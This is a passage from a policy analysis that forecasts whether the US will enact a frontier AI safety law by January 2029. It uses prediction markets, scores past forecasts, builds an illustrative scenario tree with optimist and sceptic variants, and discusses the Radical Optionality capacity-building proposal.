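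Play-money markets can be even less reliable. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* gave a law that could stop a model from being trained or deployed a 69% chance of being in force before 2029 and a 66% chance before 2030. Both figures can't be right if a law that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one. The market also showed a 34% chance for 2025 in the last weeks of that year, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd was at 1%. Total trading was 121 units of play money.

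Comments on Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question show how a trader can misuse good information. In May 2026 an apparently automated account switched its bet from no to yes after asking an AI model for a new estimate and getting 45%. Part of its evidence was that a Senate committee had approved the GUARD Act, a bill on chatbot disclosures and age checks. But the Metaculus rules exclude requirements aimed at a particular audience or application, so the bill probably would not have counted. Its better evidence was that the White House was considering mandatory vetting of new models, but the order Trump signed in June made the reviews voluntary.

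The Metaculus forecast deserves more weight than any of these prices because 820 people contributed to it. Averaging it with Manifold's copy would add little, since traders there could look up the Metaculus number.

### Scoring past forecasts

Analysts also make predictions in words, and several from 2025 and 2026 are now old enough to check. Capstone published its forecasts for 2026 shortly before Trump signed his order against state AI laws. State of AI made its prediction about such an order in October 2025. LawAI judged before the midterms that efforts to trade federal safeguards for an override of state laws would most likely fail. In mid-September 2026, Stanciuc reported that senators thought none of three AI bills would advance.

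| Source | Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capstone | Congress is unlikely to pass AI legislation in 2026, including an override of state laws | Right so far on frontier AI and the override |
| Capstone | Trump will probably try to override state laws by executive order | Right |
| Capstone | Courts will strike the order down | Unresolved |
| Capstone | States will focus on narrow laws about healthcare, employment and education | Partly wrong, because Illinois required audits of frontier developers |
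| Capstone | The White House will keep a hands-off approach to regulation | Mostly wrong |
| State of AI | Trump will issue an order against state AI laws and the Supreme Court will find it unconstitutional | Half right; no Supreme Court ruling |
| LawAI | A deal on safeguards and state laws will most likely come to nothing | Right so far |
| Stanciuc | The September Senate bills will not move | Right |

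The administration restricted who could use Fable 5, pressed OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6 and negotiated a safety pact with six companies. These actions would have badly surprised an investor who had relied on Capstone's forecast about the White House, although Capstone could defend the forecast by pointing out that the administration issued no general binding rules for frontier models.

State of AI combined two events in one prediction, which made it harder to fulfil. It said that lower-court injunctions would justify only partial credit, and that the order's approach of suing states without banning their laws outright would also affect the grade. Two separate probabilities would have been easier to score and more useful to readers.

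Verbal forecasts are hard to score because people attach different numbers to the same word. Capstone's "unlikely", for example, could mean either 10% or 40%. On the Brier scale, where lower scores are better, a 10% forecast for something that doesn't happen scores 2 × 0.1², or 0.02. A 40% forecast scores 0.32, which is sixteen times as high.

### How accurate forecasters are on legislation

Crowd forecasters did well on AI law in 2025. RAND's crowd forecast was 1%, and Metaculus users lowered their forecast of a federal AI bill in 2025 from 5% in August to 1% in October. Polymarket contracts last traded at 0.1 cents, and Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* shows that the market resolved to No. In Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, a contract on laws about language models was priced at 1 cent.

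But these successes all depend on the same fact, that no qualifying law passed, so they amount to little more than one correct forecast. Most bills fail, so anyone who predicts "no" for every proposed law will usually be right. Forecasts are also much easier to make late in the year than in January.

A track record builds up slowly. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI law a 5% chance every year and another gives it 15%. A year without a law is about 1.1 times (0.95 ÷ 0.85) as likely if the first forecaster is right as it is if the second is right. After ten independent years without a law, the ratio is only about 3 to 1. Similarly, if the Metaculus question for 2026 closes as no, that won't show that its 21% in July was wrong, since events with a 21% chance should fail to happen about four times in five.

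Researchers have better evidence on forecasting in general. Superforecasters have predicted events up to a year ahead more accurately than subject experts have. This favours the lower of the workshop's two group averages, but the workshop's question ran to 2035, far beyond that range, and its experts knew more about how the government buys and builds technology. Nay's study of Congress found that computer models can rank thousands of bills fairly well, but there is no comparable record for people forecasting contested technology laws.

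## A worked scenario tree for 2027 and 2028

The tree covers the Congress that sits from January 3, 2027 to January 3, 2029. It splits on whether a serious AI incident leads to demands for federal action, whether both chambers pass a frontier AI law, and whether the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto. The probabilities are rough judgments meant to illustrate the method, and anyone who reuses it can replace the ones that seem wrong.

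### The three splits and the reasons for the numbers

The incident has to be worse than the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, since Congress has already had months to react to that one. Suppose it counts only if it kills at least ten people or causes $1 billion of damage, and also prompts the leaders of both parties in one chamber to call for a federal law. It must also happen by June 30, 2028, because Congress would struggle to respond to a later incident before its term ends.

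The tree gives such an incident a probability of 0.4, or about 2.8% a month for 18 months. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of experiments that went wrong. More of these may become public in 2027, when Democratic committee chairs will be able to compel executives to testify. A higher probability would be hard to justify because no known incident has come close to that level of harm.

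The second split is whether both chambers pass a bill that puts safety duties on frontier developers, with penalties. The bill can pass alone or inside a larger one, but a law that only overrides state rules doesn't count. Without an incident, the probability is 0.15, well above the base rate for new bills, because the sponsors will be in the majority and already have detailed texts. But they need at least four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and their own party is divided. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described some Democrats as seeking compromise and others as wanting sweeping rules. The bill also has to compete for floor time. Schumer said after the election one of his priorities would be protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control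 of Congress* (2026).

After an incident, the probability of passage rises to 0.35. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that crises shorten the time for decisions and weaken vetoes, citing the nuclear safety norms that followed the Chernobyl disaster. It was writing about international agreements, but party leaders in Congress would face similar pressure. The probability stays below one half because opponents could still filibuster and the parties might blame each other for the incident.

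The third split applies only to bills that both chambers have passed. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, as Claims Journal reported, but the accord he signed left room for a later law, and a bill that got through the Senate would have some Republican support. The tree therefore puts the probability of enactment at 0.5 without an incident and 0.6 after one. The increase is small because public pressure would make a veto politically riskier for Trump but might also lead Congress to send him a stricter bill.

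| Branch | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, and a bill becomes law | 0.4 × 0.35 × 0.6 | 0.084 |
| Incident, and a bill passes but a veto stops it | 0.4 × 0.35 × 0.4 | 0.056 |
| Incident, but no bill passes both chambers | 0.4 × 0.65 | 0.260 |
| No incident, and a bill becomes law | 0.6 × 0.15 × 0.5 | 0.045 |
| No incident, and a bill passes but a veto stops it | 0.6 × 0.15 × 0.5 | 0.045 |
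| No incident, and no bill passes both chambers | 0.6 × 0.85 | 0.510 |
| Total | | 1.000 |

The chance of a frontier AI law is 0.084 + 0.045, or about 13%. Nearly two thirds of that comes from the incident branch, although an incident is less likely than not.

### From branches to outcome classes

The next step is to divide each group of branches among the six outcome classes for January 3, 2029.

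| Group of branches | Probability | Self-policing | State co-regulation | Federal co-regulation | Federal blocking power | Government-led development | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law after an incident | 0.084 | 0% | 10% | 45% | 35% | 5% | 5% |
| Law without an incident | 0.045 | 0% | 10% | 70% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Incident but no law | 0.316 | 5% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
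| No incident and no law | 0.555 | 5% | 70% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Whole tree | 1.000 | 4% | 59% | 13% | 9% | 5% | 9% |

The last row shows the average of each column, weighted by the probability of each group. For state co-regulation, for example, the average is 0.084 × 0.10 + 0.045 × 0.10 + 0.316 × 0.60 + 0.555 × 0.70, or 59%. The row adds up to 99% because of rounding.

Some branches with a federal law still end in state co-regulation because a law signed in late 2028 might not be in force by January 2029. Congress is much more likely to grant blocking power if it acts after an incident, since members would want to show that they could stop the next one. Without an incident, Trump would probably accept only disclosure and audits.

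If no law passes, state co-regulation gets most of the probability because three states already have frontier laws. More may follow. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that states have a political opening, and even a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. Self-policing gets only 5% because it would require Congress or the courts to remove every state frontier law. The federal classes together get 10% without an incident and 20% after one, to allow for binding executive action. Government-led development gets 5% throughout because it depends more on military rivalry with China than on a frontier AI law.

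The 10% for the catch-all branch is the sum of four estimates: 4% for safety conditions in military contracts, 2% for a court order like the one Florida requested against OpenAI, 2% for a state gaining the power to block releases, and 2% for anything else.

Binding federal rules, with or without blocking power, have a combined probability of 22%. Slightly more than half of this comes from branches where Congress enacts no law. The president has only a small chance of imposing such rules in each of those branches, but the branches together account for 87% of the total probability. An analyst who follows only Congress could therefore miss the more likely source of federal regulation.

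### Which number matters most

The enactment estimates are the easiest to dispute, because a bill that passes has probably been negotiated with the White House and vetoes are rare. Even under the divided government of 2007–2008, President George W. Bush vetoed only 11 bills. If the chance of enactment is 0.9 on both sides of the tree, the result is 0.4 × 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.15 × 0.9, or about 21%.

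That is a large change, but the chance of passage matters more. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. Passage and enactment each have two estimates, and the two change together.

| Input | Chance of a law if the input rises by 0.1 | Chance of a law if the input is certain |
|---|---|---|
| A serious incident | 14% | 21% |
| Passage by both chambers | 18% | 54% |
| Enactment after passage | 15% | 23% |

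Even if Trump were certain to sign, the chance of a law would be only 23%, because that is the tree's estimate of the chance that both chambers pass one. Doubling either the passage or the enactment estimates would double the result, but the enactment estimates are already 0.5 or 0.6 and have less room to rise.

The best early test of the passage estimate is whether the Senate Commerce Committee approves a frontier AI bill with votes from both parties by July 31, 2027. That date is late enough for a new chair to hold hearings and negotiate a text, and early enough for the full Senate to act before the presidential primaries. Suppose the committee does this in 60% of cases where both chambers later pass a bill and in 15% of the others. Approval would then raise the chance of passage from 23% to 54%, and a lack of approval by the deadline would lower it to 12%. If the vote provides no information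 about Trump's intentions, the chance that a law is enacted would rise to 31% with approval or fall to 7% without it.

The other two inputs have no comparable date. An incident can happen at any time, and the White House may not take a formal position on a bill until shortly before a floor vote.

### The optimist's tree and the sceptic's

Optimists here think federal regulation is likely, whether or not it would be good policy. They can cite Trahan's argument in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate". He thought a crisis could overcome the president's opposition, and that Democrats could add AI rules to must-pass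 bills.

The sceptic replies that the near-universal support for regulation breaks down when Congress has to agree on a text. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. That majority includes people who would be satisfied with a transparency report and people who want to ban superintelligence. The stock market is also a poor guide to the prospects for regulation. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, according to Smith, but Claims Journal attributed the fall both to fear of a new Congress and to doubts that spending on AI would pay off.

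| Input | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Passage after an incident | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Passage without an incident | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Enactment after an incident | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Enactment without an incident | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a frontier AI law | 30% | 4% |

The sceptic and the optimist disagree about every input, but their main disagreement is whether Democratic leaders and at least four Republican senators can accept the same bill. If the sceptic adopted the optimist's numbers for passage, the sceptic's 4% would rise to 17%. Adopting only the optimist's number for an incident, or only those for enactment, would raise it to 6%, so agreeing on whether Trump would sign a bill would not bring their estimates much closer.

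Part of that gap may exist because people have different laws in mind. The Democrats' plans include bills on electricity costs and on when AI companies are liable for harm, but these would count in this tree only if they also put safety duties on frontier developers. A forecast of many new AI laws and a forecast of no frontier law could therefore both be right.

The July committee vote would help to settle the question, but only modestly. Under the same assumptions as before, the optimist should give it a 35% chance and the sceptic 19%, so seeing it would favour the optimist's view by a ratio of about 1.8.

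### Choosing actions that hold up across branches

People often have to act before they know which scenario will occur. Suppose a non-profit can afford one project in 2027. It could draft a detailed licensing bill, train independent auditors, or help states defend their frontier laws in court. The licensing bill would be useful only if Congress legislates. Auditors would have work whether or not it does, because the accord and Illinois law already call for them. The court work would be wasted if a federal law overrode the state laws. The values in the table are invented.

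| Project | Value with a federal law | Value without one | Expected value at 13% | At the optimist's 30% | At the sceptic's 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a licensing bill | 10 | 0 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Train auditors | 6 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Defend state laws | 0 | 5 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

Training auditors is the best choice for the optimist and never falls more than 0.7 below the best choice for anyone else. The licensing bill would be the best choice only if the chance of a law were above 50%, so the optimist and the sceptic can both reject it without settling their argument. A tree is useful for finding such thresholds, because an analyst needs a precise probability only when it is close to a threshold.

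In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney recommends the same approach for AI policy as a whole, choosing measures that are good in as many futures as possible and that leave more options open.

### Radical optionality

The most detailed strategy of this kind comes from Winter and Bullock (2026), two legal researchers at the Institute for Law and AI. In *Radical Optionality*, they propose that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while quickly building the ability to regulate it well. They assume that AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

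The measures they propose include:

- duties to publish safety information and report sensitive details to the government, followed by audits
- legal protection for employees who warn officials about serious dangers
- more money and staff for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models
- security standards to keep spies from stealing models
- legal definitions that an agency can update as the technology changes

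The strategy is "radical" because of how much its proponents would spend on it. They argue that the stakes make a measure worth its cost even with a 95% chance that the money is wasted. They would also keep state laws in place until Congress decides what should replace them.

Several of these measures already count as co-regulation on the ladder of regulation. The strategy depends partly on Congress, because a federal duty to report or submit to audits would need a statute, which is unlikely in the scenario tree. Without one, officials could still publish voluntary security standards, make some of them a condition of federal contracts and hire more specialists with existing money. Congress could fund the testing office in an ordinary spending bill.

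People who want strict rules mainly object that capacity alone may come too late. MacCarthy and Beier point out that the cyberattacks of summer 2026 happened while companies were developing and testing unreleased models. They want legal rules for the development process itself, and an office that only collected reports could not have stopped those experiments. The timing in the tree supports their concern. If the government started building a testing office in January 2027 and needed 18 months, the chance of a serious incident before the office was ready would be 40%.

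Winter and Bullock reply that long lead times are the reason to begin now. If governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". Strict rules would need the same experts and information to work, so writing them first would not remove the delay. They also argue that governments are bad at predicting technology. For example, the personal computer made a 1992 law on home audio recording mostly obsolete soon after it passed.

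Their last argument is political. California and New York have passed transparency laws, but a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future, so people who want stricter rules should support capacity-building and keep campaigning for more. Bullock (2026) concedes that for these people the strategy "does not go far enough", but argues that it would still improve on the status quo.

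This is a good reply to anyone who would otherwise get nothing, but it is weaker if a modest law would use up the political pressure for a strong one. Winter and Bullock stress how rarely Congress passes laws, so a reporting law in 2027 might be the last frontier AI law for years. They also propose "if-then" rules, which could help. Congress would write these rules in advance, but they would take effect only after a specified trigger. For instance, a law could require government approval for new models once tests showed that a model could carry out a major cyberattack unaided. Congress would still have to agree on the trigger beforehand, and a reader of Bullock's article said that deciding when to use the option was the harder problem.

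Some people who want to halt AI development would also start by building capacity, in their case the capacity to restrict AI development itself. This is the first step in Off Switch and Halt, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also outlines. It would help in an emergency if reports and audits were too slow, but it would also give governments far more power than Winter and Bullock want.

Other critics worry that officials would misuse even modest powers. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their plan for this reason, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and they consider their remaining proposals hard to abuse. Clark, who works at Anthropic and supports the recommendations, doubts this in *Import AI 456* (2026), because a motivated government can make an authority far more forceful than its drafters imagined. The restricted release of GPT-5.6 the following month supports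 his doubt.
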